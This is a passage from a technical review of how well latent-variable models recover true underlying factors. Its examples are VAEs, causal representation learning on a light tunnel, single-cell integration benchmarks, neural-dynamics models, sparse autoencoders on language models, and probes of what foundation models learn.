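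| What goes wrong | When it happens | Tasks it damages |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits the data badly | The true posterior is hard for the encoder to match, and no simpler model fits | Generating realistic data, spotting unusual inputs |
| The latent variables mean something else | The true posterior is hard to match, but a simpler model fits equally well | Anything that relies on the meaning of a latent variable |
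| The model confuses signal with noise | The true posterior is hard to match, and the modeller uses the ELBO to choose the noise variance or the number of latent variables | Compression, removing malicious changes from an input |
| The model ignores the labels | Two groups occupy the same region of the data but are distributed differently within it | Generating examples of one group, "what if" versions of a real example |

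In a data set with a true noise variance of 0.01, the ELBO led to an estimate of 0.020. In another data set, with one true latent variable, the ELBO improved from 0.127 to 0.260 when the model had two. The average information per latent variable fell from 2.42 to 1.82 nats, so someone who wanted a compact summary of the data would have got a worse one by choosing the model with the higher ELBO.

The last row concerns models in which a few examples have a known label y, such as healthy or ill. People often add labels in the hope of fixing what a latent variable means. On an artificial data set with two overlapping groups, the ordinary model matched the data as a whole better than importance-weighted training did (0.196 against 0.694, where lower is better), but it generated almost the same distribution for both groups. It scored 15.2 and 11.5 on the separate groups. Importance-weighted training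 scored 1.4 and 1.7, although it overfitted the few labels.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Yacoby and colleagues report a similar pattern on three small data sets with labels for 10% of the examples, but only the data on Titanic passengers fit it. On a data set about diabetic eye disease, importance weighting did better both overall and for the separate groups. On a data set about contraceptive choices, it did better overall but worse for the separate groups, the opposite of the reported pattern.

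They advise training a simple classifier to predict the label from x before choosing an encoder. If the classifier does badly, the groups overlap and the ordinary encoder is risky.

### A light tunnel with known inputs

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* tested causal representation learning on real measurements from a light tunnel, which is a box containing a lamp, two rotating polarizing filters, light sensors and a camera. The experimenters set the five true factors, which are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the angle between them, and reflections at the edge of the picture show the angle of each one.

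A network trained with labels could predict the factors from new images, so the images contain enough information to recover them. Gamella and colleagues tested whether three methods could recover the factors without labels. They also ran each method on simulated data generated from the same inputs, but without the noise of a real camera.

One method uses data from experiments that each shift a single factor. Given 60,000 images, it reached an MCC of 0.891 on simulated images but only 0.285 on real ones. Its estimated graph of which factors influence which differed from the true graph by 2 edges on simulated data and by 7.6 on average on real data. The method assumes that the factors determine the image exactly, so camera noise is the likely cause of the worse results on real images.

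CITRIS, a method for time series, failed on both real and simulated data. Each factor should be predictable from the latent variables assigned to it, but the average R² for these matches was 0.092 on real data and 0.120 on simulated data. The highest R² for a wrong match was above 0.6 on both. Camera noise can't explain this failure. The published version of CITRIS used the true factors to choose among trained models, but Gamella and colleagues left this step out because a practitioner wouldn't have those factors.

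The remaining method looks for factors that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the colours from the images and light sensors, but not the filter angles from the images and angle sensors, even though each angle sensor reading is almost a copy of the angle. The image encoder had not learned the angles, although a network with the same architecture had learned them from labels.

Two of the three methods did about equally badly on clean simulated data. This suggests that training may fail to reach the solution an identifiability theorem describes, even if the theorem is correct. Gamella and colleagues tried a wide range of settings, reproduced earlier synthetic results and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they can't rule out the architecture or the limited amount of data as causes of the poor results.

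The test is informative mainly when a method fails, because passing in such a simple system wouldn't show that the method works on harder data. The experimenters also chose how the inputs influenced one another, so results from the tunnel can't show whether a method's assumptions about those influences hold in nature.

### Merging single-cell data

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many single cells. These measurements vary between laboratories, and between days in the same laboratory, for technical reasons known as batch effects. To merge many studies into one atlas, biologists look for latent variables that leave out batch effects but keep biological differences. scVI, a common tool for this, is a variational auto-encoder for gene counts, though many competing tools are not generative models.

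Nobody knows all the true factors behind a cell's gene activity, but the laboratory does know which batch each cell came from. To score the biology, the benchmarks use cell-type labels, which people usually assign by looking at the same gene activity. The score therefore measures agreement with what experts already recognize.

*Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (Luecken, Büttner and colleagues, 2021) established the standard comparison of integration methods. Atlas builders use its software, scIB, to compare methods on their own data. *An integrated cell atlas of the lung in health and disease* used it on 372,111 cells from 72 donors. *Single-cell resolution characterization of myeloid-derived cell states with implication in cancer outcome* also scored the data before merging, which is a useful baseline.

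A prostate atlas, *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers* (2026), shows how such scores combine:

total = 0.4 × batch correction + 0.6 × conservation of biology.

The weights can change which method ranks first. A method that scores 0.9 on batch correction and 0.5 on biology gets a total of 0.66, below the 0.68 of a method that scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the first method would lead, 0.70 to 0.65.

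Each part of the prostate score is the average of five measures, each scaled so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose three methods have raw values of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 on one measure, which become 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding a fourth method with a value of 0.20 changes these to 0.94, 0.97 and 1. A bad method can therefore change how much one measure counts relative to the others, and so change the ranking of the good methods.

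Several of these measures use the silhouette score, which shows how well a cell fits its own group. As *Bi-order multimodal integration of single-cell data* defines it, a is the cell's average distance to the other cells of its group, b is its average distance to the cells of the nearest other group, and

s = 1 − a/b if a < b, and s = b/a − 1 if a > b.

When cells are grouped by type to measure biology, a high score is good. When they are grouped by batch to measure batch correction, a score near zero is good because it means the batches overlap. *sciCAN*, for example, uses 1 − |S|, where S is the average of s over all cells, to score how well two types of data mix.

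Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) conclude in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* that scores of this kind can't reliably measure either property, because single-cell data typically violate the assumptions behind them. Failures are easy to construct from the formula. For example, a dataset could have four batches, with A mixed perfectly into B, C mixed perfectly into D, and the two pairs far apart. The nearest other batch for any cell in A is B, so a and b are equal and s is zero. The same is true of every cell, so 1 − |S| equals 1, a perfect score despite the large batch effect.

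A method can score higher on the measure of biology by losing information. Suppose a cell type matures gradually, so that its cells lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and another type sits at 12. A fully mature cell at 10 is on average 5 away from its own type and only 2 from the other, so its s is −0.6, although the two types never overlap. If a method squeezed the whole maturing type into one point at 5, all of its cells would get the maximum score of 1, but a biologist could no longer use their positions to study how they mature.

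The prostate atlas uses a modified silhouette score called BRAS to evaluate batch correction, but keeps a silhouette score on cell-type labels as one of its five measures of how well biological variation is preserved.

### Models of neural activity

Neuroscientists record spikes, which are brief electrical signals, from many neurons at once and fit models in which a few latent variables drive all the firing rates. They hope to learn the dynamics, the rule by which these variables change over time, because it may explain how the brain carries out a task.

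Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, tested whether a model that reproduces the activity well also gets the rule right. They first released the tests in 2025 as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. Since nobody knows the true rule in a brain, they trained artificial networks on tasks such as remembering three yes-or-no values or controlling a simulated arm. They turned each network's internal activity into simulated spikes, gave these to the models under test, and used the trained network's own rule as the correct answer.

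The toolkit's scores include Rate R², which measures how well a model predicts the true firing rates, and State R², which measures how well the true latent variables predict the model's. The usual R² for recovery measures how well the model's variables predict the true ones, so extra variables that correspond to nothing don't lower it. With three correct variables and one invented variable of the same variance, the usual R² is 1 but State R² is 0.75. State R² has the opposite weakness, because a model that found only one of the three true variables would score 1. Using Rate R² as well helps, because it can fall when a model misses variables that affect the firing rates.

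For the memory task, Versteeg and colleagues trained 35 models with between 2 and 64 latent variables. The smallest models reproduced the activity poorly. The larger ones reproduced it well but increasingly contained latent activity that the true network did not have.

In another task, the network had to remember which of two cues it had seen, and it stored the answer in the timing of an oscillation. As the fitted models grew, Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Although State R² was still high, the models' latent variables suggested that the network stored the cue in its average firing rates. A scientist who chose the model with the best reconstruction would have ended up with the wrong theory of how the network stored the cue.

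Scientists with real recordings can't compute Rate R² or State R², so Versteeg and colleagues offer two substitutes. One measures how well a model predicts the spikes of held-out neurons, and it tracked Rate R² closely across the 35 models. The other, cycle-consistency, measures how well the model's latent variables can be recovered from its predicted firing rates. If a latent variable has no effect on those rates, its values can be arbitrary without making the predictions worse, and they can't be recovered. Cycle-consistency tracked State R² closely, though it could miss a spurious variable that has a tiny effect on the rates.

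Neither substitute shows whether a model has inferred the right inputs. A brain area receives signals from elsewhere, and a model may explain the area's activity through the model's own dynamics or through inputs that it infers. On the memory task, many models did well on both substitutes but inferred the inputs very badly. Two models had latent activity almost identical to the true network's, but only the one with accurate inputs had the right stable states, which hold the memory. In the other, the inferred inputs maintained the memory instead. Versteeg and colleagues know of no score that would detect this error in real recordings.

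Their networks are also simpler than brains. The spikes come from a formula added after training, most of the scores assume a linear link between the latent variables and the logarithm of the firing rates, and the models were given the number of inputs.

### Where prediction and recovery part

In all three settings, researchers can check recovery only because someone recorded or built part of the ground truth: the settings of the lamp and filters, the batch of each cell, or the network behind the spikes. The tests are strongest where the ground truth is complete. In single-cell work, the batches are known exactly but the biology is known only through people's labels, so the biology scores are the hardest to trust.

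Whether a wrong latent variable matters depends on whether the user trains a new predictor on it. A linear predictor trained on frozen latent variables works equally well if they have been rotated. A doctor who only wants to predict a patient's symptoms could use the rival decoder in Yacoby and colleagues' example. An engineer who wants to decode an arm movement from spikes might not care whether the model represents a memory in its dynamics or in its inferred inputs.

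Retraining doesn't help someone who wants to know what would happen if one factor changed. Suppose a school plans extra arithmetic lessons, and an analyst uses the two-test model to simulate them by raising one latent variable by 1. With the original variables, raising z₁ increases the expected arithmetic score by 0.8 and doesn't change the expected reading score. With the rotated variables, raising w₁ increases both expected scores by 0.57, so the analyst would wrongly forecast better reading.

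Since both models fit the past scores, only data from an actual change can reveal that error. The school could give the lessons to some students and see whether their reading scores rise. Versteeg and colleagues similarly expect that neuroscientists will need to deliberately disturb neural activity and record from several brain areas at once to tell a circuit's own dynamics from its inputs.

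## What do these tests show about large pretrained models?

Researchers can read and change every part of a language model's internal state, because it is a set of numbers, called activations, in a computer. To look for the hidden factors behind these numbers, they usually train a sparse autoencoder on the activations from one layer of the network. They test it in much the same ways as a variational autoencoder.

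### Sparse coding as a generative model

Let x be the list of activations that one layer produces for one token (a word or part of a word). Sparse coding assumes that x is a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + noise.

Each direction d_j should represent a concept, such as legal language, and z_j should measure how strongly that concept is present. Researchers call the z_j features. There can be far more features than activations, and most features are zero for any one token.

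In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to Olshausen and Field, who used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond.

To turn the sum into a latent-variable generative model, give each feature the prior r·exp(−r z_j) for z_j ≥ 0, and let the noise be normal with variance σ². Write D for the table of all directions. Then

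−log p(x, z) = ‖x − b − Dz‖² / (2σ²) + r Σ z_j + constant,

and multiplying by 2σ² gives the usual training loss, with λ = 2σ²r:

‖x − b − Dz‖² + λ Σ z_j.

Finding the best z separately for every token is slow, so a sparse autoencoder trains an encoder that computes it in one step. The encoder returns a single value for each feature instead of a distribution, so the loss has no rate term and doesn't bound log p(x) as the ELBO does. A popular variant, TopK, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values for each token.

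Fit now has two parts, the explained variance (the share of the variation in x that the autoencoder reproduces) and the number of active features the autoencoder needs. Neither measures whether the directions match real concepts.

Sparsity helps with the rotation problem. If two concepts never occur together, the right directions need one active feature per token, while directions turned by 45 degrees need two. But sparsity can favour the wrong directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a feature for words starting with L and another for the token "lion". Suppose the two concepts add perpendicular vectors of length 1. The sparsity penalty for "lion" is 2λ with both features active, but 1.41λ with a single feature that combines them. The autoencoder can lower the penalty by using the combined feature and leaving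 the L feature inactive on "lion", a failure known as feature absorption.

### Good reconstruction, few recovered features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the gap between fit and recovery on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct total number of features and the correct number of active ones. To measure recovery, they used cosine similarity to find the learned direction closest to each true one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

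When all the true directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic test, where some directions were far more common than others, all four kinds explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

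Korznikov and colleagues credit TopK's success to its hard limit, k, on the number of active features. That limit has to suit the data, and nobody knows the right k for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a simulation in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the true features with k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50.

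A theorem explains why TopK can work at all. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt it from older work on sparse coding. Suppose that two dictionaries (tables of directions) both reproduce the data exactly with k active features per point, and that neither ever gives the same output for two different sets of k feature values. If the data also include a particular set of examples, the two dictionaries must be identical up to order and scale. The size of that set is

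k × (number of ways to choose k features out of m)².

The number of examples that the theorem gives as sufficient is 940,800 for 16 features with three active. It is about 10³⁶³ for 16,384 features with 64 active, a typical size for an autoencoder trained on a small language model. Fewer can be enough. In a simulation with 16 true directions in eight dimensions, TopK scored an MCC of 0.97 after 50,000 examples. But the theorem doesn't apply to an autoencoder trained on a language model, because a real autoencoder never reproduces its data exactly.

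An autoencoder with the ordinary penalty scored 0.63 in the same simulation, but it may have recovered almost nothing. Two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score roughly 0.6, because with only eight dimensions many directions lie fairly close together by chance.

### Looking for known concepts

To test recovery in a real language model, researchers need text whose concepts they know. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a grammar that generates sentences with labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers ran 382,459 training sentences through two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. For comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn each concept from its labels.

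They used MCC and an extended version of DCI as recovery scores. A sparse autoencoder often has more features than there are test examples, which raises the chance-level score that Joshi and colleagues calculated. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the best feature for each concept on the training sentences, then measuring its correlation with the concept on 1,007 new sentences.

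The probes had clearly higher MCC than the sparse autoencoders until the researchers made two concepts almost perfectly correlated in the training sentences. The DCI scores suggest that the autoencoders had lower MCC because they spread each concept over several features. Their disentanglement was high, meaning that most features responded to only one concept, but their completeness was low. A probe's accuracy generally kept improving until it used about ten of these features.

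*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found a similar gap between fit and recovery. It uses concepts that pair a grammatical position with a word, such as "see" as the verb. TopK autoencoders and autoencoders trained with concept labels both reconstructed the activations well, but the TopK features matched the concepts less closely. This is expected, since the TopK autoencoders were trained without concept labels.

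Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the features control the concepts they seem to represent. For each concept, they took the best-matching feature and set it to five times its highest training value, a technique called steering. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that only the edit changed the activations. A probe on the model's last layer measured how the log-odds of every concept changed. The selectivity of a feature is

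|change in the intended concept| / sum of |changes in the values of the other concepts|.

With Pythia-70M and nearly uncorrelated concepts, mean selectivity was 0.29 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.84 for TopK. At 0.29, the unwanted changes add up to about 3.4 times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine other values, so each was typically less than half as large as the intended change, but that is still a lot of interference for features with high disentanglement scores.

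When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). But features that don't interact can still be entangled, as w₁ and w₂ are in the rotated two-test model, where their effects also add up exactly.

Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work that may explain this. It found that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. Their own experiment covers only four concepts in artificial sentences, so it shows that steering can go wrong but not how often it does in ordinary text.

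### Training the same autoencoder again

Duan and colleagues chose among variational auto-encoders by measuring agreement between runs, which needs no labels. Paulo and Belrose measured agreement between sparse autoencoders, training pairs on the same activations in the same order but with different random seeds. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 features were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with four times as many features, 30% were shared.

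Training more runs only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one run. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these seemed meaningful. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run responded to characters inside longer words.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. On Pythia-160M, their TopK autoencoders reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features, far above the roughly 0.16 expected by chance in 768 dimensions. The higher agreement isn't only due to a more generous way of counting, because 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. But they used half as many features as Paulo and Belrose, who had found that agreement falls as the number of features grows. They also took the activations from a different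 part of the network and searched for the settings that gave the highest agreement.

Agreement also depends on how often a feature is active. In Song and colleagues' data, the average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common, so an average of 0.80 may not apply to a rare concept, such as a sign of deception.

Song and colleagues used simulations to test whether agreement between runs indicates recovery of the true features. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, recovery was 0.95 and agreement was 0.77. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. They therefore treat agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. But here too, runs can agree because they all make the same mistake, such as absorbing the L feature into "lion".

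In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they computed the share of the other runs that contained a similar feature. The average share was about 0.75, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

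Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Yet the unstable features together covered a smaller part of the activation space that was much the same in every run, so they weren't just noise. The runs seem to have ended up with different axes within that part, as different runs would in the two-test model when arithmetic and reading are equally variable. If so, researchers could trust the group of features without trusting any single one.

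### Random features and untrained networks

In place of a null encoder, researchers have randomized either the language model or parts of the sparse autoencoder.

Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which marked words in new text activated the feature. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), scores on this task overlapped for the trained and random networks. In smaller models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage.

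An autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words even in a random network, because the network still receives a consistent signal for each word. Those features are easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random signal, the scores for the descriptions fell to about chance. They also found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few. As with people's judgments of topics, a sensible description of a feature doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

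Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixes all the directions at random values. Another fixes the encoder weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the directions. A third lets the directions move, but keeps each one within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B:

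| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Identifying a concept from one feature (chance = 0.50) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact and leaving related facts alone | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row uses a JumpReLU autoencoder and the others use BatchTopK autoencoders. One example of the editing task is to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that people there speak French.

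In the second row, random directions do as well as trained ones. Among 73,728 features, at least one is likely to line up with almost any concept. Scores for automatic descriptions were also close, at 0.90 for full training and 0.88 for directions kept near their random starting values.

But that last baseline, which comes closest to full training overall, allows more learning than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept is about 84 degrees away. If training turns this direction 37 degrees towards the concept, the remaining angle is 47 degrees. That is a cosine similarity of 0.68, which means a feature that has captured a good deal about the concept. The fully fixed baselines are clearly worse on reconstruction and editing, so those two tests detect some of what training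 adds. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

### Benchmarks and simple probes

*SAEBench* (2025) collects the field's usual tests, including the concept and editing tests in the table. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checks whether these tests can distinguish better autoencoders from worse ones.

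Chanin first scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. Two single scores differ reliably only if the gap exceeds about 3.93 standard deviations of these repeated scores. The Targeted Probe Perturbation test removes the features most important for one concept and checks whether other concepts remain detectable. With 50 features removed, its average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, so it could hardly tell autoencoders apart. A version of the concept test that covers 113 data sets did much better, with an average of 0.763 and a smallest reliable difference of 0.004.

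A test can give repeatable scores and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin found that autoencoders' scores on Targeted Probe Perturbation and a similar test fell during training when the tests were set to remove 500 features. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes autoencoders worse.

Developers mostly compare small changes, so in practice the tests need to separate similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from seed-to-seed noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A developer who trains each variant once may therefore choose one that scored best by chance, much as Locatello and colleagues found for variational auto-encoders.

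Sparse autoencoders also need to be compared with simpler methods. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, some studies found that classifiers built on sparse features beat classifiers built on the model's last-token activations. The advantage shrank when *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) added baselines that combine the activations of all the tokens.

The simplest baseline for controlling a model's output is the difference between two averages. To make a model answer in French, for example, a researcher subtracts its average activations on other text from those on French text and adds the difference to the activations. In a test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Lamsiyah and colleagues review, the method scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on sparse features. The best settings for the two versions used different layers, so the sparse features may not explain the whole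 gap.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons test them for the wrong use. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) concedes that they may be worse for acting on known concepts but argues that they are especially good at finding unknown ones. A probe needs labels, so it can't find a concept nobody has thought of. In health research, for instance, a sparse autoencoder might reveal an unexpected property of patient records that predicts an outcome.

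This argument answers the results on probes well, but not the results on random baselines, because a random feature with a convincing description could also mislead someone exploring the data. Researchers could address this by checking each discovery without the autoencoder. They could describe the new property in writing, have people label fresh records for it, and test whether the labels predict the outcome. If they do, the discovery is valid even if training with another random seed would not have produced the feature.

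Claims about how the language model works need more evidence than this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends checking whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. It also advises researchers to report how stable their features are across random seeds, and to present them as one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true one.

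An edit can change a model's answer as intended even if the model doesn't normally use the route through which the edit works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case, in which activations were changed along one direction. The direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed the signal from the first part to the second, which the model didn't do on its own. Conversely, removing a feature can make it seem unimportant even if the model normally uses it, because another part of the network may take over.

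### Has a sequence model learned the law behind its data?

Another line of research tests whether a model has recovered a hidden structure by examining only its behavior. A model might predict taxi routes accurately without having recovered the street map, or planetary orbits without the law of gravity. In these examples, accurate prediction corresponds to good fit, and the map or law corresponds to the latent variables.

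Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with an "inductive bias probe". They first define a world model, meaning the possible states of the world and how they relate. They then adapt the pretrained model to many small artificial data sets consistent with the world model, and compare its extrapolations with those the world model implies.

Suppose two different routes end at the same street corner. The researchers give each corner an arbitrary label, train the model briefly on a few routes labeled by their final corners, and have it predict the labels of other routes. The model should give both routes the same label if it represents its location, but it might not if it relies on the last few turns. Because it could answer correctly by luck with one set of labels, the researchers repeat the test with many sets.

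When Vafa and colleagues applied the idea to a model trained on orbits, the model predicted the orbits well but didn't apply Newton's mechanics to new physics tasks. It could predict orbits without those mechanics because a planet's next position follows from the shape of its path, which Kepler described decades before Newton explained it with a force.

The main objection to these tests is that failing one doesn't show that the structure is missing. The model may contain it in a form that brief training on a small data set can't reach. It may also organize orbits in another valid way that the researchers didn't propose, a limit that Barkhof and Aziz's reference models share. Vafa and colleagues answer the first point by arguing that people use these models as tools for new tasks, so a law that the model can't apply after adapting to a task is of little practical use.
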